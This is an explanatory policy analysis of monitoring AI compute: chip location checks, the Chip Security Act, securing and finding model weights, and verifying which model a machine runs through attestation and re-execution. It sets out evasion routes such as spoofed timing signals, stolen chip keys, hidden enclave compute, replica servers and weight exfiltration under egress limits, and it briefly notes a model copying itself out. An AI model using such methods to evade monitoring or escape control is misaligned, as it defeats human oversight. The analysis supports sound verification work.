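Civil liberties groups are more concerned about the law-abiding people that monitoring would cover. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told Congress on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that privacy used to depend partly on the work it took to follow one person. With AI, a government can combine scattered data into a profile of someone's politics, religion and health without first having grounds for suspicion. The testimony is about the government's own use of AI, but records of what people ask AI models would make those profiles far more detailed. Avoiding surveillance is one reason people run models at home.

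Some researchers who study monitoring tools share this concern. Reuel and colleagues warn that such tools could be used against legitimate users, and they take no position on whether governments should adopt them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms strongest at verification and enforcement also face the most severe political objections. Established AI companies could use central control of computing to their own advantage, and officials could use it to suppress academic and open-source research.

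Vague wording can make a limited power much broader. The proposed rule on cloud customers would have required reports on foreigners training AI models with "potential capabilities" that "could be used" in malicious cyber activity. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that this covered almost any large model, noting that the definition included writing disinformation (CDT 2024). Companies would also have had to record the time and internet address of each visit by a foreign customer and keep the records for two years after the account closed. American customers might have had to prove their status with a passport. The group expected many companies to keep copies for their auditors, which could expose journalists and dissidents.

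Opponents can also point to the US government's treatment of AI companies in 2026. According to Guariglia, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk. In another EFF piece, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

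The government's voluntary scheme for reviewing models could lead to favouritism. MacCarthy writes that it apparently exempts open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new trade association, and that companies outside the exemption can hardly refuse to take part while they face the threat of export controls. Conner noted that it was still unclear in October who had access to the rules. A company therefore could not easily tell whether officials were treating it like its competitors. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy is pursuing to obtain the framework.

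None of this required a system for monitoring workloads. Opponents could reasonably conclude that a government with this record should not have one. Supporters could reply that officials already have other ways to punish a company, so monitoring would add little to their power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar point about authoritarian states, which already have facial recognition and internet censorship, and calls the additional effect of monitoring chips unclear. The additional effect would probably be larger in a democracy that does not yet have such tools.

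Spies and criminals would want the information too. The National Security Agency kept several software flaws secret to use them for surveillance, and Guariglia recalls that hostile states and criminals later exploited them. A system with access to every large AI cluster would be at least as tempting a target. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that leaks could speed up AI development by showing companies their competitors' breakthroughs, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring for anyone who supports it to slow AI down.

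### How far careful design can limit abuse

Supporters reply that a government can collect much less than the critics fear. Their usual example is the Chip Security Act, a bill on checking the location of exported chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. In one method of checking location, servers at known places send signals to a chip, and its response time sets an upper limit on its distance from them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this method doesn't need a backdoor, and that Nvidia, which opposes the bill, fears losing the trust of foreign customers.

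Critics compare the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan to let officials decrypt calls. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a researcher found a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. Supporters answer that phones already have location functions, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports. The comparison seems unfair to a system that measures only distance, because Clipper gave officials access to what people said. It better fits proposals to re-run customers' workloads and screen the contents.

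But inspectors learn less from a system that collects less. A chip's location does not show which model it runs. Even a more elaborate device on the chip can't detect what people do with the results, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges. Inspections, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would have to supply that information, and all of these raise their own questions about power. Researchers don't yet know whether hardware can confirm that a machine follows a particular rule without revealing anything else. If it can't, officials will have to choose between weak checks and intrusive ones.

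Legal limits would help in either case. For the cloud rule, the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that companies destroy identity documents promptly after checking them, and that officials use subpoenas in individual investigations instead of receiving routine reports. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. Guariglia wants members of Congress to have more access to information about the administration's actions. Because people can't challenge the misuse of secret rules, a monitoring system would need at least that much outside scrutiny.

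Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the limits would last. They expect that as the technology improves, governments will need more and more power to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and they ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They cite as a precedent the American attempt to control encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. After a long fight, court rulings and executive decisions undid most of it, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

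### Defences instead of monitoring

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society should prepare for highly capable models to be widely available. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They also want serious reform of institutions. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster.

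In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and people who report flaws to be rewarded. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether an attacker uses a registered model, a stolen one or none at all. Guariglia adds that at least 65 per cent of software vulnerabilities come from a lack of memory safety, which many modern programming languages provide, and wants the government to pay for safer software in critical systems.

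The case against monitoring leaves room for other kinds of oversight. Kapoor and Narayanan mention transparency and auditing requirements as common ground between them and people who see AI as a more exceptional danger. They also think that voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders time, if done well. They are most doubtful of measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who did not cause them, and bypass normal lawmaking. By that standard, an emergency order giving officials access to customers' workloads would be very hard to justify, while a statute requiring developers to report incidents would be fairly ordinary.

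Defences and monitoring can also support each other. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and how they spread. Toner calls the time between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and supports limited efforts to lengthen it. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and reported that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic arranged that head start by choosing who could use the model, without government monitoring. But theft of the weights would have shortened it, which is a reason to monitor unreleased models in particular.

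Whether defences alone would be enough depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long been better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders made good use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now, since they can find flaws faster than many organisations can install fixes. AI can also rewrite old programs in safer languages, but Rescorla considers it an open question whether engineers can trust the result.

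Resilience has practical problems too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all three. Toner warns that adaptation may fail if several dangers arrive within a few years. Toner also excludes the risk of people losing control of AI systems more capable than they are, because society has no experience of adapting to such a threat. Resilience measures such as better-defended hospitals would therefore not satisfy MIRI, whose case for monitoring rests largely on that risk.

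## Can every copy of a dangerous model be located?

MIRI wants governments to find every copy of a dangerous model because it thinks a single missed copy could cause a catastrophe. How close they could get depends on how much hardware the model needs and who holds its weights.

### Storing a copy and running one

Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte and fits on a single pocket-sized drive. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes:

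8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

A stored copy of a model is very hard to detect. The drive uses hardly any electricity, and the owner can encrypt or rename the file, or leave the drive in a drawer for years.

Running the model is harder to hide, because the machine has to read the weights again for every token it writes. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a computer that ran the model straight from the drive would need more than two minutes per token:

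1,000 gigabytes ÷ 7 gigabytes per second ≈ 143 seconds

The weights have to be in the memory of AI chips for the model to run at a useful speed. Thirteen H100s would be just enough to hold them, but an operator would probably use 16 to leave room for users' conversations. Each H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so 16 could read the whole model 48 times a second and generate up to 48 tokens a second for one user. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, would also have enough memory.

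Governments have little hope of finding stored copies of a dangerous model, but they have a realistic chance of finding large-scale use. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles, which a government is unlikely to notice from outside the building. But if each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, a service that writes a million tokens a second needs 1,000 chips, which appear on a bill and require an industrial power supply.

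Users who can wait for answers need fewer AI chips, or none. If a mixture-of-experts model used only a twentieth of its weights for each token, a computer could run it by reading the weights from its drive, at about 7 seconds per token, or 12,000 tokens a day. That is far too slow for a chatbot but enough to answer a few questions about a pathogen.

### Weights that only the developer holds

A developer that has not released its weights can list the places that store them, as signatories of the European code of practice may already do. But the list is complete only if nobody can take a copy out unnoticed.

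*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would have to build to prevent that. SL5 is the highest security level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. A developer at this level could plausibly defeat an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The draft standard puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each a group of machines in a single building on a network with no outside connections. Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop thieves from sending out the weights even if the other defences failed. To move a large model to another enclave, staff would have to carry it on encrypted drives. An inspector looking for copies could then count the enclaves and check the drive records.

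The limit on outgoing data relies on simple counting. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method. Suppose 1,000 employees each receive a million tokens a day from an internal model, at four bytes per token. That comes to 4 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used the whole allowance would need 250 days to remove the trillion-weight model:

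1,000 gigabytes ÷ 4 gigabytes per day = 250 days

A thief who accepted a less precise copy, at half a byte per weight, would need half as long. But text usually compresses better than weights do, so the developer could set a lower limit without disrupting its employees' work. The same paper suggests that the most capable model could send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text.

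Such a limit works better for an internal model than for a popular API. The service with 1,000 chips described earlier sends out about 10 terabytes of text a month, which is enough to hide ten copies of this model.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They don't know whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand an attack by a state. If the links couldn't, it might not be feasible to train one model across several sites. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of their protection. The draft has no measures specifically against a model that tries to copy itself out, which is one of MIRI's fears, although many of the defences against spies would help.

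### Weights on rented machines in several regions

A developer that serves a model from rented data centres can copy it to another region in minutes, so officials would learn little about where the model is now from a list filed every three months. They could instead approve a set of sites and have the developer log which machines held the weights at any given time. Export licensing would not provide this information, because the Bureau of Industry and Security removed its unenforced control on weights in November.

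Inspectors could check the log against cloud companies' bills. If the log listed 3,000 H100s serving the model in one region and the bill listed 3,400, an inspector could ask about the other 400, which could hold 25 copies. The explanation might be innocent, such as spare capacity or a different model.

The developer may also want proof that rented chips are where the cloud company says they are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that works even if the customer can't access the chip's built-in attestation. The test identifies a chip by its physical characteristics and uses a signal's response time to limit how far away it can be. The limit was 79 kilometres for a B200 in a region with many reference servers, and 298 kilometres for an older chip with fewer servers nearby. That is often enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not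 the building.

If a thief rents cloud machines to run a stolen copy, the developer's log will not record it, and the cloud company's bills will not show which model is running.

### Weights that anyone can download

Download counts on sites such as Hugging Face, the most obvious evidence of how far an openly released model has spread, are a poor measure of how many copies exist. An automated system at one company may download the same file hundreds of times, while another company may download it once and copy it to hundreds of machines. The counts also exclude copies that people pass on directly or get from other sites.

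Users then make new versions by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another. Some publish these derivatives and others keep them private. The derivatives' fingerprints differ from the original's, so officials would need a way to recognise them from their behaviour or from patterns in their weights.

Some copies are easy to find because their owners have no reason to hide them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use downloadable Chinese models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. Officials could locate many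 such copies by asking contractors what they run. Opponents of monitoring point out that this would not reach people who download a model to misuse it.

Officials also can't use the American government's voluntary review to learn which American open-weight models to look for, because it reportedly exempts them (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

### Following the chips

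Because officials cannot see stored weights, most proposals would track the chips that could run them. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, and a single training run can be spread across many of them. AI chips come from a narrow supply chain, so officials could record them at the factory or when a buyer declares them, and then keep checking on them.

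In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods the US government could introduce within about a year. The table lists the main ones, together with company declarations, which Congress has also considered.

| Method | What the checker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Smugglers forge papers and hide behind shell companies |
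| Company declaration | Accepts a company's statement that it still has all its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and controls |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers with records | Needs many inspectors; the owner may stage a display |
| Video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras, or directs an employee who carries one | AI can generate a false picture |
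| Random return | Names a chip and gives its owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office | The owner may send a replica |
| Timed signal | Measures how quickly a chip answers a server at a known place | Works only once the chip is installed and online |

Most of these methods work better with a central register of chips, their owners and their locations. Without one, an inspector who finds 5,000 chips in a building does not know whether there should be 6,000.

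Serial numbers alone are weak evidence of where equipment is. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that were already in China, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest verifying a chip's identity by switching it on and using its built-in key.

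Researchers disagree about random returns. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective, and as not very disruptive because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rate checks on posted chips lower. Tavenner reports that, of the types of check they assessed, only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The Super Micro case supports CSET's caution, although an office that tested each returned chip's key would be harder to fool than one that only read the label.

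Random returns, like the chip samples in Shavit's proposal, can catch theft in bulk but would probably miss a small one. If a company with 10,000 chips had secretly sold 16, enough for one copy of the trillion-weight model, a request for 60 chosen at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of including any of them:

1 − 0.9984⁶⁰ ≈ 0.09

### How a timed signal limits distance

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a signal takes one millisecond to get from a chip to a reference server, called a landmark, the chip cannot be more than about 200 kilometres away.

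IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way:

4.665 × 200 = 933 kilometres

China is outside that distance, so the chip is almost certainly not there. Now suppose the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal takes 24.24 milliseconds:

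24.24 × 200 = 4,848 kilometres

The area within this distance includes Japan and most of China, so officials can't tell from it where the chip is. But they know they have no proof that it is in Tokyo, and they can investigate.

A short response time is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a long one proves very little, because the owner can delay the response or the connection may be slow. IAPS found that a signal takes about 356 milliseconds to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than the round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The Shanghai measurement can't rule out any location on Earth, because a signal could travel 35,600 kilometres in half that time and no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

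Officials would therefore need landmark servers near where they expect chips to be. IAPS thought several dozen might be enough to show that chips were not in restricted countries. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

A smuggler could use a private fibre line with few delays to make a chip look closer than it would over an ordinary connection. The 200-kilometre rule would still hold, because it already assumes a perfect line. Radio or laser links could defeat the rule, because signals travel about 50% faster through air or space than through fibre. Allowing for that would raise the limit for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo itself would solve the problem.

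Stolen keys are a greater danger. A chip signs its answer with a private key, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security issue. Somebody who extracted it could use a computer in Tokyo to answer for a chip working in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by small physical differences instead, and correctly identified up to 100 per cent of them in small tests. An attacker could also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites researchers who manipulated a third of them and moved a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

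CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends tracking chips with timed signals and following up leads with physical inspections. The researchers think this combination would be affordable and would make smuggling more expensive, but they also find "significant shortcomings" that they believe have received too little attention. Their assessment is about smuggling, not about finding a particular model.

### The Chip Security Act

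Congress has been considering location checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options as periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, timed signals, and other mechanisms the Commerce Secretary chooses. The department could therefore carry out the Act without using timed signals.

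The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

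Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as practical, but other evidence supports the account. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of the method has worked on H100s, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location software, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. The industry's objection is therefore weak if it means that chips can't answer timed signals, but more convincing as a warning that a determined state could get round the system.

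In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer objects that tracking chips would create new vulnerabilities and burden trusted American companies. Hoefer prefers stricter checks on customers, closer supervision of resellers and better monitoring of cloud services. These measures would help, but shell companies can defeat them too, so they are better used alongside location checks than instead of them.

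Some supporters of tracking think the bill is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. A company that knew the date could move its chips or bring in replicas. The March version also gave the Commerce Department a year to introduce the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. Rehman also objects that a central record of each exported chip's location and user would be optional.

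A later change to companies' reporting duty could matter more than the deadlines. The March version required companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under an amendment filed with the US House of Representatives (2026) in June, the department's rule only "may include" this duty, and if it doesn't, officials might never learn that a chip has gone missing.

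By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Act was likely to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

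Even a strict version would leave large gaps in a search for models. The March text covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, so a chip that never leaves the United States would need no location check. American law also has little power over chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves.

### How many chips are in a few hands

Chips are easiest to follow near the start of the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia sells some directly and others through server makers and a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and the chips become much harder to track. The chips' final owners also vary, but the owners of the largest sites are well known.

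Tavenner gives a sense of the scale. The estimated 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China had about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. By that measure, a single leading site had the power of roughly 225,000 to 450,000 such chips. A site of that size needs its own arrangements for land and electricity, and a government can hardly overlook it. If the smuggled chips had as much memory as H100s, they could hold about 28,000 copies of the trillion-weight model:

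450,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 28,000

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and news reports have revealed more than ten schemes, but nobody knows how many others exist. Total smuggling could be twice the known amount if these schemes account for half of it, or ten times the known amount if they account for a tenth.

### Evidence that would settle each case

If only the developer holds the weights, officials could test the inventory by inspecting both listed and unlisted sites and hiring a team to try to smuggle out a harmless one-terabyte file. If several independent teams failed over a few years, and outgoing data always stayed within its limit, officials would have good reason to trust the inventory. A copy found on a foreign server would prove it wrong. Officials would also need to know whether anyone had stolen the weights before the controls began.

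If a developer rents its machines, an inspector could choose a moment in the past week and ask the developer which chips held the model then. The cloud companies would separately report which chips the developer was renting at that time. If the two lists matched in repeated checks, and timed signals confirmed the chips' locations, the government could be fairly sure where the developer's own copies were. To find copies run by other customers, it would need a reliable way to identify a model on somebody else's machine.

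After an open release, officials could not prove they had found every copy, because a single hidden drive could hold another. They could still measure how much computing capacity remained for large-scale use by counting the chips that never respond from an expected location. If 1 per cent of a million H100s never responded, those 10,000 chips could hold up to 625 copies of the trillion-weight model.

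## Can an outsider tell which model and code a machine is running?

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing whether it is being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run a stolen one. Most of the rules that supporters of direct monitoring propose depend on telling these uses apart. The inspector could watch outside signals such as power use, have the hardware produce a signed record of its software, or rerun some of the machine's past work and compare the results. More detailed evidence usually requires more access to the operator's data. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for that access, but they are still very slow.

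### Power, memory and network traffic

Different workloads leave different traces. Chips that train a large model together compute for a moment, exchange results and start again, so their power use and network traffic tend to follow a regular rhythm. The load on chips that serve a model to customers rises and falls with demand. A program called a classifier can learn these patterns from labelled examples and then sort new jobs by type.

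Researchers first studied how to identify what a machine is running so that they could run computing centres more efficiently. In the MIT Supercloud challenge of 2022, entrants tried to identify which type of neural network each job on a university cluster was training, using logs of processor and memory use. An inspector has to expect people to disguise their jobs, which the cluster's users had no reason to do.

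Cankaya describes a newer demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used a language model, Claude, as the inspector. They put Claude in a scaffold and gave it records of a machine's power draw, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature. Claude judged whether the machine was training or serving a model and how large the model was, and listed the signals it based its judgments on.

A demonstration like this doesn't establish how often the inspector would be wrong, and even a small error rate causes trouble when violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are forbidden, and a classifier judges 99 per cent of both kinds correctly:

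0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 forbidden jobs flagged

0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 permitted jobs flagged

About ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

Mixture-of-experts models could supply a more detailed signal. Ansari suggests logging which of the model's parts, called experts, each request activates, since writing code may activate different experts from recalling facts. The machines already generate this information, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) shares it with customers. Inspectors would also have to trust the operator's log, whereas they can install a separate power meter themselves.

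Two models with the same design but different weights perform the same operations in the same order, so their power use and network traffic would hardly differ, even if one was an approved model and the other a copy without safeguards. The signals also change over time. Ansari warns that as models become more efficient, the most capable ones need less computing and get harder to tell from ordinary ones. Classifiers can't identify a particular model, but they are cheap and expose little about customers, so they are a reasonable way to notice that a cluster declared for serving seems to be training.

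### A signed statement from the machine

Attestation can identify software exactly. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how attestation works and what using it for inspections would require. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship at MIRI, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

When the machine starts up, a small program stored permanently in the processor runs first. The other layers of software then start in turn, from the firmware to the operating system and the program that runs the model. Before each layer starts, the machine takes a fingerprint of it and adds the fingerprint to a running record in a protected part of the chip. The record's final value is called a measurement, and a change to any layer the record covers produces a different measurement.

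The inspector then sends the machine a random number. The machine returns a report containing that number, the measurement, and the versions of its hardware and firmware. The random number shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. The chip signs the report with a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The inspector compares the measurement with the value that approved software should produce. To be sure of that value, the inspector has to build the software from its source code and get an identical file, or trust someone else who did.

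Large models run mainly on graphics chips, which have their own memory and software. Nvidia's H100 can produce its own attestation, which the main processor can include in the report.

A matching report is good evidence of what the machine loaded, but the software may still be harmful. The report would match even if the approved program contained a line that sends every customer's questions to an outside server, so somebody has to read the code first. The measurement must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour, including its settings and the model's weights. When the security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's design for private AI, many of the weaknesses it found came from gaps in what the measurement covered, according to Gloria Z. Someone who takes control of the operating system can also change the software after it has started.

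Attestation works on ordinary programs as well as models, so it could show which scaffold a provider runs on its own machines. Each update to the scaffold would produce a new measurement, which someone would have to approve. The attestation would not cover a scaffold on a customer's computer unless that computer also had to produce one.

A larger problem is that one machine can host several protected areas, each hidden from the others. A report from one doesn't reveal what runs in the rest. Gloria Z illustrates this with a data centre of 10,000 chips whose operator hides 1 per cent of their computing. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the hidden part would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within four months:

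10,000 × 0.01 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Inspectors would therefore also need to account for all the work each chip does. Gloria Z considers this one of the problems that still lack a settled solution.

### Why the hardware is hard to audit

An inspector can read source code and rebuild a program, but can't easily check that a finished chip matches its design, and chip design and manufacturing are mostly secret. The keys that sign a chip's reports of what software it ran are an even harder problem, because a few companies, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, create or certify them. Anyone who controlled that process could in principle sign reports for software that never ran. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from chips' protected areas. Gloria Z thinks most of those flaws can be fixed, but considers auditing the hardware the biggest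 obstacle.

How much this matters depends on who is inspecting whom. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's certificate for a data centre in Texas. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to accept it, and the American government could hardly rely on reports generated by Chinese chips. Cankaya notes that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In one experiment on sabotage during manufacture, the changes to a chip were almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

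More open hardware would help. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, and says some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. However, the factories that make the chips remain closed to outsiders.

Companies have a commercial reason to improve attestation. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services around protected areas to convince users that staff can't read their conversations. An inspector could use much of the same technology. Cloud companies already rent out machines with these features, so the immediate cost would mainly be adapting the software and reviewing it. As of May 2026, however, none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offered attested inference through its ordinary API.

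Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, manufacturers would seal a separate security processor into the same enclosure as the AI chip. The processor would check jobs against a set of rules and could block those that broke them, not just report them. Governments could agree to update the rules later. An inspector would have to trust the security processor for the same reasons they have to trust any other chip. The idea also needs new hardware, which takes years to design, make and install.

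### Running the work again

An inspector can also check a machine's results. The operator keeps a record of the prompts, settings and answers. The inspector picks some of them, runs the declared model on a trusted machine and compares the results. This takes less computing time than producing the answers did, because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass.

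Exact comparison of outputs often fails, even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely next token, and got 80 different answers.

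*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal values instead of its words. As the model writes, the operator saves the 128 largest values from its last internal layer every 32 tokens, compressed into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. The inspector recomputes the values and counts how many differ in rough size from the saved ones. The table shows the results.

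| What the operator ran | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The declared model, on various chips and with various software | At most 28 |
| *Highest number the test accepts* | *38* |
| The declared model with altered instructions | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The altered instructions told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subject of homelessness or always praise tacos. The test made no errors in either direction, on models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Saving the values took about a quarter of a millisecond per token. A service that writes a million tokens a second would have to store about 0.7 terabytes a day:

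8 bytes × 10⁶ tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.7 × 10¹² bytes

The method has also worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model partly on computers that the developers did not control. Their owners received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Because owners did not know which answers would be checked, the developers could save more time by checking only a random sample.

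Ong and colleagues acknowledge that light fine-tuning and small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect than a different model. That is a serious limit for a government, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The saved values also show only that somebody ran the text through the declared model, not that the model wrote it.

### Checking the choice of words

Karvonen and colleagues therefore check how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. To vary its answers, common software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

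total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the operator and the inspector use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, and only rounding should make their totals differ.

Suppose the inspector's highest total is 7.31 for "river", but the operator's record has "stream", for which the inspector gets 7.30. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the inspector got 4.20 for "stream", the gap would be 3.11, and rounding probably wouldn't explain it. The inspector averages these gaps over many tokens because a single gap is weak evidence. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest.

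Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. In one, the operator had secretly compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4 to save memory. The method distinguished this set-up from honest operation almost perfectly after 300 tokens, roughly the length of a long email. Compression of the model's working memory was subtler and took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version, which compares internal values as TOPLOC does, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights.

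Results were weaker when honest operators used different chips. For the largest model, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although another way of combining the gaps restored most of its accuracy. One widely used program differed from the reference about as much as a compressed model did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest examples. Under a law, someone would have to decide which programs count as honest. The dishonest set-ups involved compression, wrong settings and sampling errors but not fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a model stripped of its safeguards.

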